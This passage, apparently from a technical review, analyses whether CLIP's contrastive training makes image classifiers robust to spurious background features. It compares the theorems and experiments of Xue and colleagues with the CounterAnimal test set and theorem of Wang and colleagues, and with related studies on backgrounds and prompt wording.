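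Xue and colleagues call the mechanism intra-class contrasting. The wrong captions for a picture of a brown cow include those of other cows. The cow's appearance helps to tell these apart, but the grass hardly does, since it looks much the same everywhere. The same algebra shows how much this contributes. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the full loss and two variants, for $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and a near-perfect correlation. One variant removes mismatched pairs of the same class. The other treats all pictures of a class as matches for one another, as supervised contrastive learning does, and adds a linear classifier.

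| Training | Weight of core to spurious feature | Correlation fails | Correlation holds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full contrastive loss | 2 to 1 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 81.2 |
| No contrast within a class | 3 to 2 | 63.1 | 95.2 | 79.1 |
| All pictures of a class as partners | 1 to 1 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Labels | Not fixed by the theorem | At most 33.3 | At most 100 | At most 66.7 |

Xue and colleagues' expression for the supervised contrastive variant's accuracy where the correlation fails tends to $\Phi(0)$, which is one half. The variant is therefore at chance level there, although they state that it gets almost everything wrong.

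Contrasting a picture with others of its class accounts for only six points of the 19-point gap between 50 and 69 per cent. The other 13 come from matching each picture with its own caption of that particular cow rather than with the class.

### The tree and the green leaves: features shared between classes

A model can also learn about a class from pictures of other classes. Trees in pictures labelled "tree" usually have green leaves, while the only bare trees may be in the background of wolf pictures. A label-trained classifier sees only the label "wolf" for these pictures, so it learns nothing about trees from them. If the caption mentions the bare tree, contrastive training can teach the model that trees aren't always green.

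In the model for this case, classes come in $m$ pairs. Each pair has its own core feature, which is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and its own spurious feature, which is $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$. The two features of a class always have the same sign in the training data, but the sign of the spurious feature is random in the true distribution. When $\alpha > 1$, the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature. Both features also appear in images of every other pair, scaled down by a factor $\beta < 1$ and with independent signs.

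The covariance of a core feature with itself, multiplied by $m$, is $A = 1 + (m-1)\beta^2$. Its covariance with the matching spurious feature, also multiplied by $m$, is $\alpha$. Each of the other pairs adds $\beta^2$ to the core feature's covariance with itself but nothing to its covariance with the spurious feature, because independent signs cancel out. The tree itself therefore counts more relative to the colour green when more classes have trees in the background.

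When the spurious feature has the wrong sign, a picture's score for its own class is $A - \alpha^2$. The highest score for a class in another pair is $\beta(A + \alpha^2)$. The model gets every test picture right if the first is larger, which requires

$$1 + (m-1)\beta^2 > \alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1/3$, the fraction on the right is 2, and the condition becomes $m > 18\alpha^2 - 8$. At $\alpha = 10$, the value in Xue and colleagues' example, contrastive training needs more than 1,792 pairs, or 3,584 classes. At $\alpha = 2$, it needs more than 64 pairs.

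Sharing is essential because at $\beta = 0$ the condition reduces to $1 > \alpha^2$, which is false for any strong spurious feature. Too much sharing is also a problem, because other objects in the picture then compete with the main one. At $\alpha = 10$, the best $\beta$ is about 0.62, and even then the model needs more than 1,107 pairs.

For label training, the accuracy on the true distribution is at most

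$$50\% + \frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2 - 8}.$$

At $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$ this comes to 55.4 per cent, which Xue and colleagues round up to "at most 60%". Both methods classify every image from the training distribution correctly, so they differ only in robustness.

At $\alpha = 2$ the denominator is negative, so the bound gives no information. With $\beta = 1/3$, the bound drops below 100 per cent only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 5.1, and the contrastive model then needs more than 460 pairs. Together, the two theorems therefore prove an advantage for contrastive training only when there are more than 920 classes. Label training might still do badly with fewer classes, but the theorems don't establish whether it does.

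Feuer and colleagues found that adding YFCC pictures from other classes helped a contrastive model under shift and hurt a label model. This looks like an effect of the same mechanism, but the contrastive model gained about as much on the reference classes, so the extra classes may have improved its accuracy generally, with no special effect on spurious features.

### How much the captions have to mention

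So far the captions have mentioned everything in the picture. Xue and colleagues next remove some detail from the captions and calculate how accuracy changes.

In the cow model, suppose a caption describes the particular cow with probability $\pi$ and otherwise just contains the word "cow". The core feature's weight falls from $1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ to $1 + \pi\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. (The published theorem has $\pi^2$ in place of $\pi$, but the proof gives $\pi$.) With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and a near-perfect correlation, accuracy where the correlation fails is $\Phi\left(\pi/(1+\pi)\right)$. This is 69 per cent when all the captions describe the particular cow, 63 per cent when half do, and 50 per cent when none do. Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference, because the prompt doesn't contain the grass feature.

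In the tree model, a caption always mentions the feature that defines the class and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. Accuracy is 100 per cent when

$$\pi\,(m-1) > \frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2 - 1 + \beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2},$$

and at most 50 per cent when the left side is smaller. At $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the right side is 1,791. Captions that mention only half of the other features therefore need about twice as many classes to have the same effect.

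When $\pi = 0$, the captions contain only the labels. The tree model then gets at most 50 per cent right, no better than a model trained on labels, and Xue and colleagues conclude that such captions do not improve robustness.

The cow model doesn't quite support that conclusion. With bare class names as captions, the contrastive model is still right half the time where the correlation fails, while the label-trained classifier is right at most a third of the time. Both methods now have the same information, so the captions can't explain the difference. With the linearised loss, the contrastive model only compares each picture with the class averages and can't memorise exceptions, as the label-trained classifier does. Part of the theoretical gap between contrastive and label training therefore comes from this difference in memorisation. Large networks trained with CLIP's actual loss may well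 be able to memorise exceptions too.

### Coloured digits and real photographs

Xue and colleagues tested the cow model on handwritten digits from MNIST. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training set, 99.5 per cent of the low digits had a background in one of three shades of blue, and the rest had one of three shades of red. For the high digits, the colours were the other way round. In the test set, every digit had a random background. The exceptions in the training set were about ten times as common as the theorem on label training allows, which made the problem somewhat easier for the label-trained network.

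Each caption was a list of numbers, with the first describing the digit and the second the colour. A specific caption gave the value for the exact digit or shade, and a vague one gave the average for its group. Both methods used LeNet, a small convolutional network, as the image encoder, so the encoder was no longer linear. The contrastive model used a loss close to CLIP's.

The results matched the theorem. When the captions described the digits specifically, the contrastive model was more accurate than the label-trained network on the random backgrounds, but it lost much of that accuracy when the descriptions were vague. The specificity of the colour descriptions hardly mattered. The label-trained network again had the highest accuracy on digits with the training colours.

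A caption giving the exact digit amounts to a finer label, and a classifier trained on all ten digits would have had the same information. Xue and colleagues compared the contrastive model only with a classifier trained on the two groups, so the experiment shows that detailed supervision helps but doesn't establish that the contrastive loss is necessary.

They then used photographs from COCO and Conceptual Captions. To save computing time, they trained only small three-layer networks on top of the frozen image and text encoders from OpenAI's CLIP. They varied the network width from 16 to 8,192 units to get models with different accuracies. They measured reference accuracy on held-out pictures from the same collection, and shifted accuracy as the average over ImageNet and the five shifted datasets commonly used in this literature, restricted to about 320 classes.

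At the same reference accuracy, contrastive training on captions was more accurate on the shifted sets than label training for both collections. On Conceptual Captions, this held with four CLIP image encoders. Supervised contrastive learning and SimCLR did about as well as label training there. Replacing the captions with class names made the contrastive model less robust. However, the label-trained networks had higher reference accuracy, so the two methods reached similar accuracies on the shifted sets. Xue and colleagues expect contrastive training to have a clearer advantage with more data.

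These tests provide only weak evidence about where CLIP's robustness comes from. OpenAI had already trained both frozen encoders together, so pictures and class names were aligned before the experiment. A contrastive network on top can preserve that alignment, while a label-trained network has to learn its classifier from scratch. The comparison may therefore show that contrastive training preserves existing robustness better than label training does, not that it produces robustness.

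One experiment avoids this problem. Xue and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on between a quarter and all of the pictures, once with the normal loss and once with a loss that left out mismatched pairs from the same class. The models trained without these pairs were less robust, as the cow model predicts. The small networks had not shown this effect, which Xue and colleagues attribute to those networks' limited capacity. The experiment is the best direct evidence that contrast within a class improves robustness, but it covers only four training-set sizes and compares two contrastive losses with each other, rather than contrastive training with training on labels.

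### How much depends on the assumptions

CLIP's encoders are deep networks and its loss is not linear. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* partly connects linear analysis to CLIP by showing that, for a class of losses that includes CLIP's, each training step amounts to a singular value decomposition of a contrastive covariance matrix. The linearised loss penalises all wrong captions equally, while CLIP's loss most strongly penalises those the model scores as most similar to the image. These will often be captions of the same class, so CLIP's loss may strengthen the contrast within a class.

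Linear encoders are a more serious simplification. In the model, one matrix multiplication extracts the cow and the grass equally easily. In a real photograph, green texture is probably much easier to detect than the shape of a cow, so a network may learn it first. The theorems leave out this difference in difficulty, which could work against the core feature under either method.

High core variance, here variation among cows, raises the weight of the core feature but also makes that feature less reliable. The table shows both effects for a near-perfect correlation, with accuracies in per cent.

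| $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ | Weight of core to spurious feature | Correlation fails | Overall | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 to 1 | 65.5 | 82.8 | 97.7 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 69.1 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| 2 | 5 to 1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

The 69 per cent in the example is the highest figure the theorem gives for any core variance. If the core feature varies little, the contrastive model relies heavily on the background and falls 15 points short of what is possible. Contrastive training would therefore protect a class whose members all look alike, such as a traffic sign, less than it protects cows.

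The result depends on the model also making both features equally strong on average. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) make the spurious feature stronger in the same model and prove that contrastive training then does badly where the correlation fails.

Each caption in the cow model contains the exact value of the core feature, as if every photographer described the cow's build, colour and pose. The tree model requires more detail, because every picture contains some amount of every feature. With 3,583 pairs, a caption would have to mention thousands of things, while the median Flickr caption in ImageNet-Captions has 17 words. The theorems are evidence that detailed captions help, but weaker evidence of how much detail is enough.

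The number of classes, along with the uninformative Flickr captions, may help explain why Fang and colleagues found no gain from captions on ImageNet's pictures. In the cow model, half of the wrong captions come from the picture's own class. Fang and colleagues used 1,000 classes and batches of 1,024, so at each step a picture was compared with only about one other caption from its class on average. Contrast within a class would then have little effect, unless CLIP's loss gave that one caption a lot of weight.

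**Prompts centred on the true distribution.** Xue and colleagues' prompt for "cow" contains no grass. They compare this with averaging several templates, but averaging over phrases such as "a good photo of a cow" and "a bad photo of a cow" does not remove grass that the text encoder associates with the word "cow". *SAGE* (2025), a paper on reducing such biases, describes this problem. If most training pictures for the phrase "a photo of a landbird" show land, the phrase's text vector can come to include land even though the phrase doesn't describe the background.

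A prompt can also miss the centre of its class because a word is ambiguous. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the internal components of CLIP models, found that the models resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, which fits the theory. The models did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

In the cow model, a biased prompt would lower accuracy where the correlation fails. Suppose the prompt contains an amount $s$ of the spurious feature for every unit of the core feature. With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and a near-perfect correlation, this accuracy becomes $\Phi\left(1/(2+s)\right)$. A prompt centred on the training data has $s = 1$, which gives 63 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for an unbiased prompt. Accuracy stays above 50 per cent for any positive $s$, so the contrastive model still outperforms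 label training even with a badly biased prompt.

OpenAI's CLIP depends on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, which shows the same birds against water and land. CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water but only 70.1 per cent on land. It recognised 99.1 per cent of landbirds on land and 90.5 per cent on water. The test can't separate a bias in the prompts from a bias in the image encoder, but it shows that CLIP's training did not remove the spurious feature.

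The theory also requires a text classifier. A linear probe is trained on labels, so Xue and colleagues expect it to start relying on spurious features again, however good the encoder is. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which sorts ImageNet pictures by how strongly they show spurious features, reports a clear drop in effective robustness when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet replaces CLIP's text classifier.

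## The view that the contrastive objective adds no protection

Wang and colleagues conclude that contrastive training protects a model from spurious features no better than training on labels does. Their analysis drops an assumption in Xue and colleagues' cow model, which treats the animal and the grass as equally strong signals. They also object to the usual test sets because their makers designed them around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers. A model trained on web data may rely on different backgrounds, so they built CounterAnimal, a test set based on the backgrounds that mislead CLIP.

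### A test set built on CLIP's mistakes

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wild plants and animals. Wang and colleagues selected animals from ImageNet's class list and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed by hand any photographs with damaged pixels, the wrong animal, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then gave each photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, water, sky or road, and left out those whose background was hard to name.

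Wang and colleagues used a single CLIP model to select the test photographs. The model was a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that divides each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, trained on the 400 million image-text pairs of LAION-400M. It classified the photographs among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name. Wang and colleagues kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than five points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy for that animal became the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the hard group.

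The finished set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model used to select them recognised 97.62 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.91 per cent on grass. Its accuracy fell from 87.76 per cent for vultures against the sky to 41.84 per cent for vultures in trees, and from 56.92 per cent for dung beetles on earth to 17.02 per cent for those on a person's hand.

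Every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard group. A ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, lost 20.00 points when trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion image-text pairs. It lost 14.42 points when trained on DFN-2B, whose makers used a trained filter to choose good pairs. An ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier trained on ImageNet lost only 9.99 points.

The last two models have almost the same accuracy on the easy group (85.03 and 84.97 per cent), but on the hard group the CLIP model scored 70.61 per cent and the ImageNet model 74.98. In this comparison the ImageNet model is 4.4 points more robust, which reverses the usual ranking.

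ImageNet models do not always drop less than CLIP models. The largest CLIP models lost less than most of the 15 ImageNet models, and one, trained on five billion filtered pairs, lost 6.56 points, less than any ImageNet model. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, larger networks helped a good deal, cutting the drop from 20.00 points for the ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for the largest. More data of the same kind helped much less. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M lost 20.94 points, only 0.94 more than the one trained on LAION-2B.

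Wang and colleagues also credit filtered data with making CLIP more robust. Some of that gain probably comes from higher accuracy. Interpolating between two larger LAION-2B models gives a hard accuracy of about 71.7 per cent at an easy accuracy of 85.03 per cent, slightly above the DFN-2B model's hard accuracy.

### Selection on one model's errors

An obvious objection is that CLIP models were used to select the test on which they then did badly. Wang and colleagues say they meant the set to be biased towards CLIP. They also showed how much the choice of selecting model matters by repeating the whole procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which produced a set they called CounterAnimal-I. The table gives easy and hard accuracy in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

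| Model | Training data | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected CounterAnimal) | LAION-400M | 67.1 / 37.0 / 30.2 | 57.3 / 37.6 / 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 / 53.2 / 20.0 | 68.7 / 52.1 / 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 / 70.6 / 14.4 | 83.4 / 68.8 / 14.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, also filtered | 89.3 / 79.9 / 9.4 | 88.9 / 77.1 / 11.8 |
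| ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | ImageNet | 81.4 / 66.1 / 15.4 | 80.7 / 53.0 / 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 / 75.0 / 10.0 | 85.1 / 66.6 / 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network | ImageNet | 89.1 / 81.5 / 7.7 | 89.9 / 77.2 / 12.7 |

The CLIP models are more robust on CounterAnimal-I. Averaged across the two sets, the drop is 14.5 points for the DFN-2B model and 14.2 for the ImageNet ViT-B/16. For the larger pair, ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt-L, it is 10.6 and 10.2. The average isn't a neutral benchmark, because the two models used to select the sets differ in strength as well as in training, but it gives no evidence that either family is generally worse at ignoring backgrounds.

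Wang and colleagues read the reversal as support for their method. Web pictures and ImageNet pictures contain different accidental links between animals and backgrounds, so a test for CLIP has to use the links in CLIP's own data. To check that theirs does, they searched LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind, and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. By their counts, the easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed. The Arctic fox was one exception, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass.

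This is a reasonable defence of CounterAnimal as a way to find CLIP's weaknesses. It also fits Fang and colleagues' view, because it traces each model's weaknesses to its training images. But it does not help isolate the effect of the loss, because the CLIP and ImageNet models differ in many other ways, and the ImageNet models had been trained on labelled photographs of these same animals.

The wording of the prompt matters too. When Wang and colleagues averaged OpenAI's 80 templates instead of using the single prompt from the selection step, the DFN-2B model's hard accuracy rose from 70.61 to 74.33 per cent, within a point of the ImageNet ViT-B/16, while its easy accuracy hardly changed. They acknowledge that the selection had mainly overfitted to the prompt, but add that ImageNet models still generally did better. A gap does remain for LAION-2B. With the averaged templates, a ViT-L/14 trained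 on it reached 83.43 per cent easy accuracy and 69.44 per cent hard accuracy, against 83.74 and 72.69 for an ImageNet ViT-L/16.

The ranking also conflicts with *From What to How*, where CLIP models beat linear classifiers, though this comparison doesn't isolate the loss either. The test measures how well a model separates true pictures of a class from pictures that contain only something associated with it. Some of the associated features came from failures found inside CLIP models, and others from 50 spurious features that earlier work had documented. Larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones here too.

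### Unusual backgrounds or harder photographs

A vulture in a tree differs from a vulture in the sky in more than its background. Its wings are folded, and branches may cover part of it. Flamingos in the sky are flying, while those in water are usually standing. Two later papers examine how much of the gap between the easy and hard groups comes from the background itself.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, traced each of CLIP's answers to the part of the picture that produced it. They grouped similar patches, blocked the model's attention to one group at a time, and measured how far the similarity between picture and text fell. They counted an error as driven by the background if the patches that mattered most for it lay mainly outside the animal.

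A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23 per cent of the errors in the easy group and 7.26 per cent in the hard group. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0 per cent of the easy photographs and 3.4 per cent of the hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the groups. In 60.4 per cent of errors, the model confused similar-looking classes, such as taking a jaguar for a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the rest of the difficulty to viewpoint, scale and similar factors.

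Agarwal and colleagues' method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. Even if a model looks only at the jaguar when it answers "cheetah", an unfamiliar background may have tipped a close decision. Their own test set, COVAR, suggests that this happens. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, and by more than 50 points for some classes.

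OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was wrong on 47.8 per cent of these edited pictures, and the method attributed 15.6 per cent of those errors to the background. These background errors affect about 7.5 per cent of the pictures and account for less than a third of the fall in accuracy, even though Agarwal and colleagues meant to change only the background. Either the method misses many of the errors that backgrounds cause, or the editing model also damaged the objects.

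Removing the background is a more direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animal with a segmentation model, which finds the outline of each object. They put it on plain grey, cropped the picture around it and gave the result to a CLIP ViT-L/14. The gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained.

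The cropping also enlarged small animals, so scale may account for some of those 6.5 points and is unlikely to explain much of the remaining 8.5. Rubinstein and colleagues do not identify what causes the rest, concluding only that the hard photographs may be harder for many reasons. The cut-outs were imperfect, and a weaker segmentation method left a gap of 12.7 points, so better outlines might reduce the gap below 8.5.

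Together, the two studies support the view that backgrounds matter to CLIP, but that the drop on CounterAnimal overstates how much. The ImageNet models lost about 8 to 20 points on the same photographs, as one would expect if the hard group were partly just harder for any model.

### A stronger background in the cow model

In their theorem, Wang and colleagues use the same encoders, loss and two features as in the cow model, and change only the strength of the background. The spurious feature has mean $\mu a$ instead of $a$, where $a$ is $1$ for one background and $-1$ for the other. The number $\mu$ measures how strong the background is compared with the animal, and they interpret a large value as a background that fills much of the picture. Below, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the core feature.

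The theorem requires

$$\mu \geq 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

along with a core feature that varies more than the spurious one, and encoders with at least as many input dimensions, roughly, as there are training pictures. Under these conditions the model gets at least about half of the test pictures wrong when the background doesn't match the class.

The reasoning follows the cow model's. The core feature again has the weight $1+\sigma^2$, but the background's weight rises from $2p-1$ to $\mu(2p-1)$, where $p$ is still the probability that background and class agree in training. The score for class $y'$ is therefore

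$$y'\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + \mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}\right].$$

If the background hardly varies, a cow off the grass has core feature $1+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable, and spurious feature $-\mu$. With a near-perfect training correlation, the bracket becomes $(1+\sigma^2)(1+\sigma\varepsilon) - \mu^2$. The background strength $\mu$ is squared because a stronger background both gets a larger weight in training and has a larger value in the test picture.

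The model is right when the bracket is positive, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+\sigma^2-\mu^2}{\sigma(1+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

Accuracy is below one half as soon as $\mu^2 > 1+\sigma^2$.

The published proof gives the background a weight of $2\mu p - 1$ and the test picture's background a mean of $-1$, but these values match the stated model only when $\mu = 1$. Because $1+\sigma^2/2$ is never smaller than $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, the published condition is stricter than necessary, and the conclusion still holds after the correction. The table gives accuracies in per cent for $\sigma = 1$, from the corrected formula.

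| Strength of background, $\mu$ | Correlation fails | Correlation holds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Xue and colleagues' case) | 69.1 | 93.3 | 81.2 |
| 1.41 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| 1.5 (Wang and colleagues' minimum) | 45.0 | 98.3 | 71.7 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 99.9 | 57.9 |

A background feature twice as strong as the animal feature is enough to make the model fail when the animal is not on grass. Wang and colleagues add that a real photograph contains many background features, and a strong link between any one of them and the class name could cause such a failure.

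The theorem shows that contrastive training can fail badly, but it doesn't cover label training, so it can't show that contrastive training is no better. Xue and colleagues cite a bound of one third for a label-trained classifier where the correlation fails, and that bound applies when $\mu = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$, the contrastive model's accuracy doesn't fall to one third until $\mu$ reaches about 1.7. A label-trained classifier would presumably also do worse as the background became stronger, so the contrastive model might keep some of its lead.

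### Fine-tuning on planted colours

Wang and colleagues compare the two objectives in a pair of experiments. For the first, they built ColoredCOCO, which shows nine kinds of object from COCO on coloured backgrounds. In the training pictures, each kind of object has its own background colour 80 per cent of the time, and the rest are spread over ten other colours. In the test pictures, the background colours do not match the ones the objects had in training.

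They then fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models in three ways. Two used CLIP's own loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that also named its background colour. The third added a new classifier to the image encoder and trained both on labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Colours as in training | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
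| ResNet-50 | None | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 94.4 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions naming the object | 95.7 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions naming object and colour | 94.1 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 94.8 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions naming the object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions naming object and colour | 97.1 | 1.7 |

Fine-tuning made every model depend on the colour, whichever loss it used. Most of the results are far below the 11 per cent that guessing would give, so the models were probably choosing the class that had been paired with the test colour in training. The contrastive loss did better than labels in one case, with 21.0 per cent against 1.3, but slightly worse with the ResNet-50. Before fine-tuning, the planted colours lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than two points. Its web data contained no such link between objects and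 colours, and fine-tuning on a small set that did contain one removed its robustness.

CLIP may have failed because its text encoder represented the captions poorly. The second experiment therefore uses coloured digits and replaces the text encoder with a perfect code, a list of zeros and ones that marks which digit and which colour a picture contains. Wang and colleagues show that the contrastive objective then amounts to two ordinary classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour, and they train the model on those tasks.

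One experiment compared contrastive training with training on digit labels in 24 settings, with between two and ten digits and different amounts of correlation between digit and colour. On digits with random colours, the two methods never differed by more than about 3.5 points, and contrastive training was ahead by 0.8 points on average. Giving the network the colour as well as the digit during training made hardly any difference.

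Neither experiment is a fair test of Xue and colleagues' theory, because the captions never describe two objects of the same class differently. In ColoredCOCO, captions for a class differ only in background colour. In the digits experiment, every zero has the same code for its digit. Contrast within a class therefore carries no information about the core feature, and Xue and colleagues also predict little or no protection in that case.

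Their own digits experiment, in which the contrastive model was more robust, differs in that its captions could give more information about a digit than the label did. The two sets of results are compatible if detailed captions improve robustness and the contrastive loss alone does little.

### Where the two theories part

The main assumptions and results of the three theorems are as follows.

| | Cow model (Xue and colleagues) | Tree model (Xue and colleagues) | Wang and colleagues |
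|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the spurious feature compared with the core | Equal | Any, including ten times as strong | At least $1+\sigma^2/2$ |
| Variation within a class | Core feature varies a lot, spurious feature very little | Core feature always the same for a class | Core feature varies more than the spurious one |
| Features shared between classes | No | Yes | No |
| What captions mention | Everything at first, then less | Everything at first, then less | Everything |
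| Bound for label training | At most a third right where the correlation fails | Close to half right, for a strong spurious feature | None |
| Contrastive training where the correlation fails | 69 per cent for $\sigma = 1$ | 100 per cent with enough classes | Below about half |

The cow model and Wang and colleagues' theorem give the same formula when $\mu = 1$ and differ only in which values of $\mu$ they consider. If the animals vary more, the core feature gets a larger weight, so the background can be stronger before the model's accuracy falls below half. The boundary is at $\mu^2 = 1+\sigma^2$, which gives $\mu = 1.41$ when $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 2.24$ when $\sigma = 2$.

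In the tree model, a strong background doesn't rule out robustness when classes share features, because pictures of other classes show that the core and spurious features can occur separately. If no features are shared, robustness requires the spurious feature to be weaker than the core one. Wang and colleagues' model has the same boundary when $\sigma = 0$, so the theories agree where their assumptions coincide. By allowing shared features, the tree model seems closer to web data, where snow appears in pictures of many things besides polar bears. But its theorem requires a great many classes and captions that mention more than the main subject.

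**What captions mention.** Wang and colleagues assume complete captions, so their result doesn't depend on poor text. Their model can be combined with Xue and colleagues' treatment of incomplete captions, in which only a share $\pi$ of the captions describe the particular animal. The core feature's weight is then $1+\pi\sigma^2$, and the model does worse than chance off the usual background when

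$$\mu^2 > 1+\pi\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and bare class names, this happens for any background stronger than the animal. It happens above a strength of 1.22 if half of the captions describe the particular animal, and above 1.41 if all of them do. Without sharing between classes, captions can therefore change the outcome only when the background's strength is between the animal's and 1.41. Whatever the captions contain, the model stays above chance below that range and fails above it.

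The relevant measure is therefore how much real captions reveal about the particular object beyond its class. One could collect many captioned photographs of one kind of animal, hide the backgrounds, and see how often the captions can be matched to the right animals. A result near chance would put $\pi$ close to zero and favour Wang and colleagues. A much better result would favour Xue and colleagues, provided that the background was not too strong. For the tree model, the relevant measure is how often captions mention things other than the main subject. Flickr text would probably score low on both measures, and COCO's captions should score higher.

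ColoredCOCO would also allow a direct test, because each of its pictures already has five human captions. Fine-tuning on those captions, with the colours planted as before, would supply the detail about individual objects that Wang and colleagues' short captions lacked. If accuracy on the changed colours stayed near zero, the planted colour would be too strong for captions to overcome, as Wang and colleagues' theorem allows. A large rise in accuracy would support Xue and colleagues' account.

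## Does the text classifier carry the robustness? Prompts against trained heads

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with class vectors that its text encoder makes, so part of its robustness might come from this text classifier. Researchers have tested this by rewording the prompts and by replacing the text classifier with a head, a linear layer trained on labels. Rewording the prompts has little effect on effective robustness. A head trained on ImageNet removes much of it, probably because of the ImageNet data rather than the absence of text.

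### Rewording the prompts

Fang and colleagues ran a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred sets of prompts. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names with one to ten random words around them. The class names came from OpenAI's list, from WordNet (the dictionary database behind ImageNet's categories) or from both. They averaged over 1 to 80 templates and allowed at most one, two or four synonyms per class.

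Prompt wording changed accuracy considerably. OpenAI had already found that putting "a photo of a" before the bare class name added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Some of Fang and colleagues' prompts also increased effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate.

To test whether such an increase meant anything, they mixed CLIP with a classifier that guesses at random, a control that adds no knowledge. This is like tossing a biased coin for each picture to decide whether to use CLIP's answer or a random guess. With 1,000 classes, a guess is right 0.1 per cent of the time on any test set. On most of the shifts, rewording changed effective robustness about as much as this mixing did.

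Mixing can raise effective robustness because of the shape of the baseline trend. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the trend as

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 0.4896,$$

where $x$ is ImageNet accuracy. The table applies this formula to two invented models, a robust one and an ordinary one that lies exactly on the trend. Accuracies are in per cent and effective robustness is in points.

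| Invented model | Answers not guessed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | All | 70.0 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
| Robust | 80% | 56.0 | 50.4 | 43.4 | 7.0 |
| Robust | 50% | 35.1 | 31.6 | 25.8 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary | All | 70.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 80% | 56.0 | 45.8 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 35.1 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 2.9 |

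Replacing some of the robust model's answers with guesses lowers both accuracies in the same proportion, so its ImageNetV2 accuracy stays at 90 per cent of its ImageNet accuracy. On the trend, this ratio falls from 82 per cent at the top of the table to 77 per cent when the model guesses a fifth of its answers. Guessing therefore moves the model further above the trend, although it makes the model worse on both test sets. A prompt improves robustness only if it gives higher ImageNetV2 accuracy than such a mixture of answers and guesses at the same ImageNet accuracy.

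Wording does matter where a class name is unclear. *From What to How* measures the probability that a randomly chosen true picture of a class scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Fuller class names combined with templates raised this probability by 0.15 for words with two meanings, such as "crane", by 0.06 for compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", and by 0.12 for pictures with misleading writing in them. When the misleading picture only contained a spurious feature of the class, the change was −0.005 (standard error 0.012). Better wording can therefore help CLIP with ambiguous names, but it doesn't stop the model from relying on spurious features such as the background.

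The gain from averaged templates on CounterAnimal is only an apparent exception, because Wang and colleagues had selected its photographs with a single prompt.

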